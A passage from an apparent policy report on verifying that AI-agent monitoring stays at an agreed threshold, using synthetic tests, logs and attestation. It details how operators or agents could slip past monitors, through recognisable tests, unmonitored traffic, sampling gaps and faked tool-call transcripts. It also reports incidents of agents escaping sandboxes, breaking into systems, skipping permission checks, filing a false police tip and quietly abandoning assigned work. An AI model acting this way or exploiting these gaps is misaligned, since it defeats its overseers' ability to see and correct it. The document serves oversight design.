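To find out whether screeners' results on projections predicted how well they detected real items, Buser and colleagues compared results from about 1.2 million projections and 728 screeners with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose detection rate on projections was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

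But the screeners caught a larger share of the projections than of the real items (79%). Buser and colleagues therefore warn that a screener who detects 90% of projections may not detect 90% of real threats. They consider the method suitable for comparing screeners and for tracking performance over time. A verifier mainly needs the second use, because it wants to know whether the pipeline still performs as it did when the parties agreed on the threshold.

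The projections became less informative over the years. The screeners' average detection rate rose, which made it harder to tell good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues could not determine how much of the rise came from greater skill rather than familiarity with the images. The airport had two collections of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of the images every year. A verifier of AI agents can avoid the familiarity problem by using each test only once, since writing a new session costs much less than producing a new X-ray image.

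Judging an individual takes many tests. To reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners, the airport needed 93 projections per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the screener, a level that required between 159 and 324 projections per screener. The example operator has about 31 reviewers, so a verifier would need thousands of tests to assess each of them fairly, but far fewer to assess the pipeline as a whole.

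### The effect on alertness

Airports also use projections to keep screeners alert. Real bombs and guns are extremely rare in daily screening, and people are more likely to miss a target that rarely appears. Projections make threats appear more often on screen and give screeners immediate feedback, which should help attention and motivation. Buser and colleagues describe this as an aim of the method, but they did not compare screeners with and without projections, so their results don't show how well it works.

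Projections can measure fatigue but do not prevent it. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of screeners at airport checkpoints. When the workload was high, the share of projected threats they detected began to fall after ten minutes, at first by 2% and then more steeply. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the European Union allows screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that period.

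Reviewers of AI agents face a similar problem. In the running example, 18 of the 5,000 flags a day are real, or fewer than one in 250. The verifier would have to add about 150 flagged tests a day to match the airport's rate of 2.9%. Reading them would take seven and a half hours, or 3% of the daily review time. It is uncertain whether this would make reviewers more attentive, because reading a long transcript differs from glancing at an X-ray image. The operator could find out by giving teams different numbers of tests and comparing what share of them each team catches.

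Feedback can also make reviewers less careful. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who encounter threats only as projections may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once they learn from the machine that it contains no projection. A reviewer who has seen harmful actions only in tests might relax in the same way on learning that a flag is not a test. This is another reason for reviewers to log a verdict before asking the verifier whether a flag is a test.

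### How many tests reveal a lower catch rate

Suppose the verifier draws its tests from the same kinds of harmful action as the reference set. The pipeline should catch 90% of them at a threshold of 0.70 and 75% at 0.80. The verifier accepts a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an honest operator and wants a 90% chance of noticing the loosened setting. Under the usual normal approximation, the number of tests needed is

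n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 1.282 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.90 − 0.75)]² ≈ 49.

The figure 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false accusation, and 1.282 to the 10% chance of missing the change. The square roots measure how much the result of a single test varies at each setting. The formula divides by the difference between the two catch rates and squares the result, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tests.

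With 50 tests, the verifier would become suspicious at nine or more misses. By exact calculation, an honest operator has a 6% chance of that many misses, and an operator with a threshold of 0.80 has a 91% chance. If the verifier repeats the tests every month, an honest operator will fail about once every year and a half. The verifier should therefore treat nine or more misses as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a breach.

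At two tests a day, the series takes 25 days, and by then the loosened monitor has missed about 75 harmful actions it would have caught at 0.70. The verifier could run all 50 tests in one day, which would increase that day's flags by at most 1%, but a sudden burst of similar sessions would be easier to recognise.

A perfect result also leaves some uncertainty. By the sampling rule given earlier, n tests without a miss put an upper limit of about 3/n on the true miss rate, with 95% confidence. After 50 tests without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as 6%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss.

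In the running example, though, a perfect result should worry the verifier. A pipeline that catches 90% of such actions has only a 0.5% chance of catching all 50 test actions. Either the tests are easier than the reference set, or someone at the operator can recognise them.

### Tests just above the threshold

Most harmful actions in the reference set score well above 0.80, so the pipeline flags them whether the threshold is 0.70 or 0.80. Only the 15% of tests that score between 0.70 and 0.80 can show which threshold is in force. If the verifier uses only actions with reference scores between 0.72 and 0.78, every test should produce a flag at 0.70 and none should at 0.80. If the monitor gives an action the same score each time, one such test is enough.

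Scores vary more between runs when the monitor writes an assessment before giving a score. If repeated runs on the same action have a standard deviation of 0.03, an action with a reference score of 0.75 has about a 5% chance of scoring below 0.70, and the same chance of scoring 0.80 or more. A verifier that runs five such tests and suspects a change after three or more misses will wrongly suspect an honest operator about once in a thousand series, and will overlook a threshold of 0.80 equally rarely. Five tests near the threshold are therefore much more reliable than 50 from the whole reference set. One such test a day would reveal an accidental change within a few days.

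With exact scores, the verifier can also work out the current threshold. If an action that scores 0.75 goes unflagged, the verifier can try one at 0.87, then keep testing the midpoint of the remaining range. Starting from a range of 0.70 to 1, five tests narrow the threshold down to an interval of 0.01, assuming the operator doesn't change the setting in the meantime.

The table shows the average number of tests that would reach a reviewer after several of the changes described earlier. The verifier spreads its tests over all traffic, and scores are exact.

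| What the operator does | Of 10 tests that score 0.75 | Of 50 tests like the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the agreement | 10 | 45 |
| Raises the threshold to 0.80 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Subtracts 0.10 from every score | 0 | 37.5 |
| Caps flags at 2,000 a day, highest scores first | 0 | 37.5 |
| Drops 60% of flags at random | 4 | 18 |
| Exempts agents that take a tenth of all actions | 9 | 40.5 |

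Tests near the threshold better reveal most of these changes, but they can't distinguish a raised threshold from a lowered score or a cap. The log can help identify the cause. If the record of a missed test shows a score of 0.75 and a flag but no review, the operator lost the test action after comparing its score with the threshold. If the record shows a score of 0.65, the problem is in the scoring.

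These tests work only if the reference score is right. A monitor reads the session around an action, so the score may change if the live system returns file names or error messages that the verifier didn't expect. The verifier should rescore each test on the transcript that the pipeline recorded, and discard the test if the new score falls outside 0.72 to 0.78. The parties need to agree on that rule beforehand. Otherwise the operator could dispute every missed test, or the verifier could discard only the tests that the operator passed.

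Tests near the threshold show that it is still at 0.70, but an operator could keep it there while replacing the monitor with one that scores other harmful actions much lower. The verifier also needs some tests from the whole reference set to see whether the catch rate has changed.

### Looking for exempt traffic

An exemption is harder to find because only tests that land in the exempt traffic can reveal it. If the operator exempts 0.2% of its traffic, the same sampling rule means the verifier needs about 1,500 randomly placed tests for a 95% chance that at least one lands there.

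The test actions should be ones that the monitor almost always flags, with reference scores near 1. If they were like the reference set, the pipeline would miss about 150 of the 1,500 even if nothing was wrong, and the three that land in exempt traffic on average would be hard to notice among those misses. If the monitor practically never misses the test actions, each failure is worth investigating. Running 1,500 tests over a month means 50 a day, and reading all 1,500 takes 75 hours, or 1% of the month's review time.

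If the verifier knows which kinds of agent the operator runs, it can send a few tests through each and quickly find a kind that is entirely exempt. For 20 kinds, two tests each, or 40 in total, are enough. But the operator may have forgotten a route, as Anthropic forgot its human-feedback platforms when it wrote its first Risk Report. To include forgotten routes, the verifier can draw random entries from outside records, such as a model provider's bills, and send a test by the same route as each entry.

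If the monitor reads only a sample of traffic, it may miss a test action because it never read it, whatever the threshold. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitor reads 0.2% of one type of internal traffic, and the security incidents that led the company to raise a risk rating in August 2026 all occurred on that type. At that rate, a single request has a 0.2% chance of being read, while a session of 20 requests has about a 4% chance that at least one is read. At a 25% sampling rate, the chance for the session is more than 99%. The verifier should therefore test with complete sessions of realistic length, because an isolated action would make sampled monitoring look worse than it is.

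### A flag rate is not an end-to-end catch rate

Anthropic and OpenAI already use synthetic tests on the monitors that read their internal agents' transcripts after the fact, according to a 2026 GovAI study. Both companies construct transcripts containing the kinds of harmful action that a misaligned model might take, then check whether the monitor flags them. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of the monitoring from what the two companies publish, and it knows of no other company that has published anything on the subject.

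OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI objects that outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. In the running example, employees might notice only the two most blatant of the day's 20 harmful actions, each with a score of 0.97. A monitor with a threshold of 0.95 would also flag both, so the operator could report a perfect result.

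Anthropic's published flag rates have a different gap, because later filters can discard what the monitor flags. Suppose 95% of the verifier's tests reach the monitor. The monitor flags 90% of those, a later filter passes on 80% of the flags, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they read as harmful. The share of tests that a person recognises as harmful is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.62.

The operator could truthfully publish a flag rate of 90% when more than a third of the tests end without anyone noticing the harm. GovAI makes five recommendations that would close most of this gap. Companies should

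1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report what fraction of those the reviewers then escalate;
4. report how much time passes between an attack and its detection;
5. make sure that the synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real misaligned model might attempt.

An outsider could do the multiplication above with the figures from the first three recommendations, but whether the result is meaningful depends on the fifth. Because companies would be reporting on themselves, the outsider would still have to trust their figures. A verifier that writes its own tests and inserts them at the gateway can measure the end-to-end rate directly.

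### What the later filters lose

In an April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes adding five transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise to a day's traffic. The pipeline's second-stage filter, which removes 95% of the flags from one of the company's two monitors, forwarded four of the five. With so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the filter for its other monitor. It also says it regularly updates the filters without measuring how many true cases they lose, so the result may not apply to later versions.

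The same report describes two real incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but the second-stage filter passed neither to the researchers who review the most worrying cases. Anthropic believes this was because the filter concentrates on high-risk behaviour, and says it would have liked to see both incidents. The monitor and the filter were in effect using different definitions of what was worth reporting. An agreement between an operator and a verifier should therefore apply the same definition of a harmful action to every stage, and the tests should include harm that is serious but not catastrophic.

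Later results appear worse. thezvi reports that the second stage lost most of the true cases in two tests in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. It also reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185. Removing 95% of flags, as in April, is a reduction by a factor of 20. In the running example, a 185-fold reduction would leave about 27 of the 4,982 false alarms a day. If the filter also lost more than half of the true cases, fewer than nine of the 18 would reach a person. An operator might accept that loss, since nine true cases among 36 flags are much easier to spot than 18 among 5,000. But the agreement in the example doesn't allow it, and the verifier can't decide whether to permit it without knowing what share of true cases the filter loses.

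Thezvi points out that the damage depends on which cases the filter drops. If it drops them more or less at random, enough will remain to reveal a persistent problem. For example, if the filter drops 60% of true cases at random and an agent takes five harmful actions, the chance that it drops all five is only about 8%. But if the filter always drops a particular kind of action, an agent could repeat that action indefinitely without anyone finding out.

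A verifier can tell these possibilities apart by sending several tests of the same kind. If 60% of tests are lost at random, the chance that ten tests are all lost is 0.6%. So if all ten test uploads of customer data disappear while most other tests get through, the filter almost certainly has a blind spot for such uploads. An average over all tests could hide this.

### When the operator can recognise the tests

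An operator might recognise the tests and apply the agreed threshold only to them. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of doing something similar with its diesel cars. Software in the cars detected official emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

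The software could detect the test because the test always followed the same procedure. Steering wheel position, speed and drive length all distinguished a car in a laboratory from one on a road. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where these signs of a test were absent.

Developers can build a machine-learning model to mislead an audit in a similar way. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) examines two popular methods for explaining a model's decisions. Both methods feed the model altered versions of a record and observe how its output changes. These altered records often look unlike any real person's data. Slack and colleagues built a model that discriminated, for example by race, on real records but gave harmless answers on records that looked artificial. The explanation methods often failed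 to reveal the discrimination.

An operator that can recognise only some of the tests gains less. If it recognises half of them and applies a threshold of 0.70 to those but 0.80 to all other traffic, it flags 82.5% of tests like the reference set. The verifier then needs about 170 such tests, instead of 50, to distinguish this rate from 90%. Tests that score just above 0.70 are much less affected. If scores are exact, there is a 97% chance that the operator will fail to recognise, and so fail to flag, at least one of five. Even if it recognises 90% of these tests, 29 give the verifier a 95% chance of detecting the violation, but no number is enough if it recognises them all.

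The verifier therefore has to make the tests hard to recognise. Airports have not fully managed this. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of the projected images at one airport to be unrealistic, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could make the method less effective. A screener who notices an artificial image has identified only that test, but an operator's software could apply what it learns to every later test from the same source.

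Blind insertion is the most direct remedy. The verifier uses ordinary accounts, varies the tasks and timing, and sends harmless sessions from the same accounts so that an account's name doesn't reveal which sessions are tests. Before using a set of tests, the verifier can mix them with real transcripts and ask people who haven't seen any of them to pick out the tests. If they do clearly better than chance, the tests need more work.

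Some of the harmless sessions should have reference scores a little below 0.70. An operator that suspects an account and flags everything from it would flag these too, contrary to the agreed threshold. Airports can similarly show screeners complete prepared images of bags, some without threats. Buser and colleagues note that this also allows airports to measure false alarms, which they can't do by adding threats to images of passengers' own bags.

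### Replaying real incidents

The verifier can also build tests from real incidents. It removes personal data, replaces the targets with harmless ones and replays the rest of the session. These tests contain the false starts and irrelevant details of real work, which are hard to invent convincingly.

Anthropic's April report gives some evidence that real cases can be harder to flag than synthetic ones. The newer version of one monitor flagged every transcript in a synthetic set showing dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven internal transcripts that staff had selected because of reckless behaviour or security risks. The previous version had flagged 92% of the synthetic transcripts and six of the same seven internal ones. Seven cases are too few to establish a difference, especially since staff picked them. But an operator that reported only the synthetic results would have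 shown an improvement and left out the slightly worse result on real cases.

Investigators can also test a search of old records by checking whether it finds incidents they already know about. Anthropic discovered that Claude models had reached the internet during supposedly isolated security evaluations and broken into other organisations' systems. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents, so it could at least detect incidents of this kind.

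Four successes are weak evidence on their own, however. The exact calculation that the 3/n rule approximates gives an upper limit of 53% for the miss rate. Anthropic had also discovered the fourth incident by scanning transcripts. A scan is likely to find incidents that another scan has already found, so the miss rate for unknown incidents may be higher than the known ones suggest. A verifier should prefer incidents discovered in another way, such as through a complaint from the affected organisation.

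The operator will know its own past incidents and could add a rule that recognises them. The verifier can reduce this risk by using incidents from other organisations, if those organisations will share them, or by changing the system, language and order of events in an incident while keeping its structure.

### Committing to scores before the tests are revealed

The operator will eventually learn about even well-disguised tests, because the verifier must reveal them so that the operator can correct its incident records. An operator that could still edit its scores at that point would pass every time. The parties can prevent this with the tamper-evident log described earlier, in which the operator's regular commitments fix the records. A round of tests would go as follows.

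1. The verifier writes a list of its tests, with their contents, routes and reference scores, and sends the operator a commitment to the list.
2. The tests enter with the day's traffic. The operator logs a score, the threshold applied and a decision for every action, and commits to the log every ten minutes.
3. The reviewers handle the flags, and their verdicts also go into the log.
4. After the 24-hour deadline for the last test has passed and the operator has committed to the log again, the verifier reveals the list.
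5. The operator produces the log record for each test and proves that it was in the log before the list became known. A test without a record counts as a miss.

Without the commitment in step 1, a verifier could leave out tests that the operator passed or add tests that were never sent. The commitment protects the operator from an unfair accusation because the operator can check the revealed list against it.

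If the verifier revealed the tests in step 4 as soon as the scores were fixed, the operator could tell its reviewers which flags to read carefully. The scores would still be genuine, but the test would no longer measure human review. A reviewer who has already logged a verdict on a flagged test can be told sooner that it was a test, which preserves some of the quick feedback that airport screeners get. The verifier must keep the missed tests secret until the deadline, or the operator could find and review them in time.

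This procedure prevents the operator from correcting its results afterwards, but not from recognising a test when it arrives. The operator must decide how to treat each action before learning whether it is a test. To save review time and still pass, the operator must apply the agreed threshold to everything that might be a test. If the tests closely copy real incidents, this includes real incidents of the same kind.

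In the running example, such an operator would apply 0.70 to anything that resembled a known type of harm and 0.80 to the rest. It would still break the agreement and avoid reviewing many of the 3,000 flags a day between those scores. But it would catch most of the three harmful actions among those flags if they resembled the tests. The operator can safely neglect only the kinds of harm it expects the verifier never to imitate. The verifier should therefore regularly add new kinds of harm to its tests without telling the operator in advance which ones.

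## What can still go undetected when all the checks are combined?

The table below assumes a strong version of each check. The verifier has a full copy of the log and can compare it with outside records, an enclave signs every score together with the threshold, and test actions go through every known route. "Detects" means the first affected records contain the evidence. "Statistically" means the verifier has to draw a sample or notice a shift in the figures.

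| What the operator does | Log and outside records | Attestation and reruns | Synthetic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the threshold to 0.80 | Detects | Detects | Statistically |
| Lowers scores before logging them | Statistically | Detects | Statistically |
| Replaces the monitor or its prompt | Statistically | Detects | Statistically |
| Logs some actions without scoring them | Detects | Misses | Statistically |
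| Keeps some agents out of the log | Statistically | Misses | Statistically |
| Drops flags after scoring | Detects | Misses | Statistically |
| Lets reviewers close flags unread | Statistically | Misses | Statistically |
| Keeps to 0.70 only for actions that look like tests | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| Runs agents outside the agreed scope | Misses | Misses | Misses |

If an operator lowers scores before logging them, the only sign without the enclave's signature is a drop in flags, which could have innocent causes. The signature exposes the change because it covers the score the monitor actually gave. But the enclave signs only what it receives. The gateway's sequence numbers show which logged actions never got a score, and outside records can show which actions never reached the log. Only the tests show whether a reviewer who opens a flag would recognise harm. The tests are useless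 if the operator can recognise them all, but treating them specially doesn't help the operator get past the log and the enclave, which cover every action.

The checks also share parts, so they can fail together. If the log and the enclave both get their actions from the gateway, both miss an agent that bypasses it. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's August report, makes a similar point about the marker that switched off both blocking and logging on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. The post recommends that an independent service write a receipt for each request before letting it through, and that engineers regularly feed known violations into the pipeline, but acknowledges that sampling can still miss rare events.

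### One day of combined checks

Suppose the verifier in the running example does the following every day.

1. A program searches the full log for scores of 0.70 or more without a review, and for scores that differ from those the enclave signed.
2. The verifier picks 29 random entries from a code-hosting service's records and looks for each one in the log.
3. It reruns the monitor on 33 random records, or about 1,000 a month, in case someone has broken into the enclave.
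4. It sends ten test actions, five with scores between 0.72 and 0.78 and five with scores near 1.

The reruns cost about 40 cents, and the tests add half an hour to the day's 250 hours of review.

An operator now has no easy way to save 150 of those hours. Raising the threshold to 0.80 leaves 3,000 high scores without a review, and subtracting 0.10 from the logged scores means they no longer match the enclave's signatures. If the operator moves 60% of its traffic off the gateway, about 17 of the 29 outside entries will have no log record. If it tells reviewers to close the 3,000 lowest-scoring flags unread and invent plausible review times, they will also close all five tests near the threshold as harmless. Reviewers who read the flags and recognise 90% of such tests would miss all five only once in 100,000 days.

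Smaller gaps are much harder to find. Suppose the operator keeps 0.1% of its traffic, or 1,000 actions a day, off the gateway. In a month the verifier matches 870 outside entries and sends 300 tests. Even if each of these has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing in the hidden traffic, there is a 31% chance that none does. Hiding so little traffic saves the operator almost no review time, but the hidden actions could belong to the agents with the most dangerous access.

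### Agents outside the agreed scope

The verifier can check only the machines and accounts it knows about. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers what outside evaluators working within AI companies could test, OpenAI says that less than 0.1% of its traffic goes unmonitored. That figure does not measure the share of risk that comes from the agents behind the unmonitored traffic.

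Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives much more detail on sampling rates. Anthropic had not agreed these rates with an outside party, so they do not show a breach, but they show how uneven coverage can be within one company. The table lists the rates given by thezvi and rud.is, along with a calculation of how many requests an agent must make for an even chance that the monitor reads at least one. The calculation assumes that each request is sampled randomly and independently. "Extended thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

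| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read | Requests for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking replies in the most common agent software | Reply | All | 1 |
| Other extended-thinking replies with signs of tool use | Reply | 5% | 14 |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, in common coding agents | Prompt and reply | 25% | 3 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and reply | 0.2% | 347 |
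| Any traffic | Prompt and reply | 0.02%, not consistently | 3,466 |

These rates apply to most internal users. The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags, and at some point it receives roughly half of the text that agent software handles. Later filters select about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) a week for researchers to read.

Unlike fixed exemptions, random sampling prevents an agent from knowing which requests the monitor will read. But Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict some gaps in the monitoring coverage, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It left the details out of the public version. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they did not name these. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the pipeline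 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

The agents described earlier, which deleted jobs on one of Anthropic's sensitive computing clusters, had no monitor coverage at all. In the running example, none of the three kinds of check would have found such agents. There would have been no log records for a program to search and no scores to rerun, and a test would have reached the agents only if the verifier had known of the route they used. They were noticed because they deleted jobs, but an agent that had only copied the jobs' data might have gone unnoticed.

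Some of Anthropic's other unmonitored traffic is logged, so investigators can still read it after an incident, but they had no such record in this case. Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks.

When Anthropic announced wider monitoring of its internal agents on 31 August 2026, it admitted that its earlier work had overlooked evaluations, where it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company acknowledged in a 26 October filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that monitoring still does not cover every internal and external deployment.

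Agents on a cluster use computing time, so a verifier could narrow such gaps by comparing the accounts that started jobs there with the accounts in the monitoring log. The verifier would need access to the cluster's own records, which the operator controls. The agreement also has to define its scope well. If it covers only a named coding product, the operator can leave research agents on the same cluster unmonitored without breaching it. A definition based on what an agent can reach is harder to get around. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists activity that involves sensitive data, production systems, model weights and training infrastructure, and explicitly includes evaluation runs and calls to subagents. It also suggests testing whether agents can make their own traffic bypass the monitor.

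### Transcripts that don't match the actions

All three kinds of check can also pass when the transcript is false. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they learned to fake their tool calls. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the commands and outputs in the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done.

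Suppose an agent in the running example copies customer data while its transcript shows a routine backup. The log preserves the transcript unchanged, and the enclave correctly attests that the agreed monitor scored the transcript 0.05. A rerun produces the same score. The verifier's tests also pass, because the script that runs them accurately records its own actions.

The gateway should write the record from the command it carries out, not from the agent's account of it. The verifier should also compare the content of log records and outside records when it matches them. For example, a storage provider's record of a large download would contradict a transcript that shows a backup, even though both records exist and their times agree.

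### Short changes between checks

An operator could raise the threshold for an hour and then restore it. If the log is complete and every score is signed, the verifier will find about 125 unreviewed scores between 0.70 and 0.80 the next day. A verifier that relies only on tests would probably miss the change, because one test near the threshold each day, at a random time, has a 4% chance of falling within a given hour. If the operator repeated the change every day, the verifier would have a 72% chance of catching it at least once in 30 days.

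An operator gains little by not running the agreed threshold for a random hour, since this saves only about six hours of review time. The danger is greater when someone chooses the hour, such as an engineer who wants one awkward job to run without interruption or an agent that has gained access to the settings. Testing more often only helps a little here, so the verifier needs evidence that covers every action.

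The example agreement also leaves a gap by letting the operator make emergency changes and report them within a day. A threshold of 0.80 could therefore be in force for almost 24 hours before the verifier learns of it. The parties could limit how often such changes are made and how long they last. They could also require reviewers to later read the actions that would have been flagged at 0.70, which is easy if the log contains their scores.

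### Reviewers who see a flag but don't judge it

Under the example agreement, every flag must reach a human reviewer. A reviewer can meet that requirement by opening a flag, waiting three minutes and marking it harmless. Test flags that contain obvious harm expose a reviewer who isn't reading at all, but they don't show how well an attentive reviewer judges a doubtful case.

Anthropic reports such errors in a related setting. Its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. The reviewers were judging training tasks rather than agents' actions, but they also had to decide whether an automated flag was correct.

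Having a second person reread a random sample of dismissed flags finds few errors when harm is rare. Suppose reviewers in the running example wrongly dismiss two of the day's 18 true flags. Rereading 100 of the nearly 5,000 dismissed flags at random has a 4% chance of finding either one. Testing reviewers with borderline cases would be more efficient, provided that the parties agree beforehand on what a good reviewer should conclude. The agreement can also require a written reason for each dismissal.

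*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that transparency standards should measure how reliably the whole review process catches problems, and how reliably the human reviewers do in particular. A low score for the reviewers would suggest that a company has handed much of the review to AI and that its staff could no longer take over if the AI monitors failed. The paper estimates that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. It cites one company whose monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and escalates about 50 of them to people. A verifier could learn little about the reviewers' judgement unless its test transcripts were alarming enough to be among those 50.

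### Collusion between operator and verifier

Breaches can also go undetected if the verifier does not want to find them. A large customer might prefer a cheaper service to a stricter one, and an auditor might fear losing the contract. Such a verifier could tell the operator which actions are tests, rerun only records that the operator suggests, or leave failures out of its report.

A tamper-evident log makes some kinds of collusion riskier. Because witnesses hold the signed tree heads, a second verifier can repeat the log check years later and draw its own sample for reruns, as long as the operator still has the transcripts. Leaking the tests is harder to prove, because the operator's records will look excellent. Catching all 50 tests in a series may look suspicious, since an honest pipeline would hardly ever do so, but colluding parties who know this can deliberately miss five.

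The operator and the verifier can agree to raise the threshold to 0.80 without hiding anything. The example agreement allows any change the verifier consents to, so this isn't a breach, although other people may depend on the monitoring. Better checks can't solve this problem. The agreement would have to give someone else a say, or at least require the parties to publish the setting and every change to it.

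### Harm unlike any test

A verifier can test only for harms that someone has thought of. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes one that few people would have anticipated. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to carry out example tasks on random web pages. The model found a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no investigator wasted time on it. A monitor that looks for sabotage or stolen data might have classified the submission as ordinary form-filling.

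A monitor that scores individual actions can easily miss work that agents leave undone, because no single action may be suspicious. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an experiment in which several Claude agents were supposed to find training data that looked harmless but would make a model misbehave. One agent became uneasy about the task, decided only to polish existing methods, and wrote this in the agents' shared notebook. Others followed its example. The automated scores stayed normal, and staff found out three days later, when someone wondered why progress was slow and read the notebook. Thezvi thinks that the agents' reluctance was understandable and that the process was more at fault than the model.

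The choice of test attacks can distort the measured catch rate. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) studies this with a monitor that OpenAI formerly ran, based on its model GPT-5.4, and an agent based on the open model Qwen 3.8 27B. The agent, monitor and tasks stay the same while the attacks vary, so differences in the miss rate come from the attacks. The study considers an evaluation before deployment, when nobody yet has examples of the dangerous behaviour the agent might produce.

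In the running example, suppose five of the day's 20 harmful actions are of a new kind, and the monitor catches only 30% of these but still catches 90% of the other 15. On average it flags 1.5 + 13.5 = 15 harmful actions a day, the same number as if the operator had secretly changed the threshold to 0.80. Yet the operator has kept to the agreement, and every test based on the reference set still gives the expected result.

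Thezvi suggests that every output, however harmless it seems, should have some random chance of being flagged, and that monitors should also flag behaviour they can't explain. Random reading would reveal widespread problems but few rare ones. If the monitor normally misses two harmful actions a day, people who read 100 random unflagged actions every day for a year would have about a 7% chance of finding any of them. Keeping transcripts is more useful, because investigators can search them again once they know what to look for. Anthropic found the homicide tip in a review of old evaluation transcripts, which it began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The agreement can support such searches by setting a long storage period.

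### A threshold that is badly chosen

Even if the operator follows the example agreement perfectly, the monitor misses two harmful actions a day, or 730 a year. That may be tolerable if the worst an agent can do is write a file badly, but not if it can shut down a hospital's computers.

Lowering the threshold might help, but it would require more review. In the example, 7,000 actions a day score between 0.60 and 0.70, so a threshold of 0.60 would add 350 hours of review a day, more than doubling the work, to find at most two more harmful actions. Below-threshold testing can inform this choice, but people must still judge how much review is justified to prevent a harmful action.

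A well-chosen threshold can also become unsuitable when the operator replaces the agents' model or gives the agents new powers. The example agreement requires the verifier's consent for changes to the monitoring but not to the agents, so the verifier might keep confirming a threshold that no longer suits the agents' work. The parties could agree to repeat the test on an updated reference set every six months, and whenever the agents gain access to a new kind of system.

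### In force, effective and safe

Even when the threshold is in force, the monitor may not catch harm and the system may not be safe. Suppose that on one day every score in the log is genuine and reviewers read all 5,000 flags in time. The threshold is then in force for the agents that the agreement covers. But the share of harmful actions that the monitor caught depends on how many there were, which the verifier can't learn from the log. The verifier has to estimate that share from tests, and the estimate holds only for harm that resembles the test cases.

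Suppose the monitor flags an agent deleting a customer's database at noon, and a reviewer opens the flag at nine the next morning. The threshold was in force and the review met the 24-hour deadline, but the data was gone. To prevent that loss, the operator would have needed a monitor that blocks actions before they run, tighter permissions or a backup, none of which the threshold agreement requires.

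Part of Anthropic's case for low risk, as thezvi summarises it, is that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so much before succeeding once that monitoring would catch it at least once. If each attempt had an independent 90% chance of being caught, only one agent in a thousand would get through three attempts unnoticed. But monitoring may miss similar attempts for the same reason. Thezvi objects that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during evaluations, and that the company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

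The level of risk can also change while the monitoring stays the same. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to rud.is, the main reason was that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real targets on the internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Confirming that a monitor's threshold was still at the agreed value would not have revealed that change in risk.

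## Who could carry out these checks, and what do current rules and practice allow?

Almost every check requires the operator to give the verifier information, some of it far more sensitive than the rest. A signed tree head reveals only how many records the log contains, while a single transcript can include a customer's data or the operator's source code.

| Check | What the verifier needs | What it learns |
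|---|---|---|
| Log unchanged | Every signed tree head, with consistency proofs | How busy the agents are |
| Flags reviewed in time | A copy of the log | Scores, decisions, times and reviewers' codes |
| Log complete | Records from a cloud provider, code host or customer | What the agents did on those systems |
| Attestation | The monitoring program's source code and the hardware maker's public certificates | How the monitor works |
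| Reruns | The monitor and a sample of transcripts | The content of those transcripts |
| Test actions | Accounts at the gateway and a line to the reviewers | How the pipeline treats the tests |
| Quality of review | Reviewers' decisions and reasons, with the flagged transcripts | The operator's most worrying incidents |

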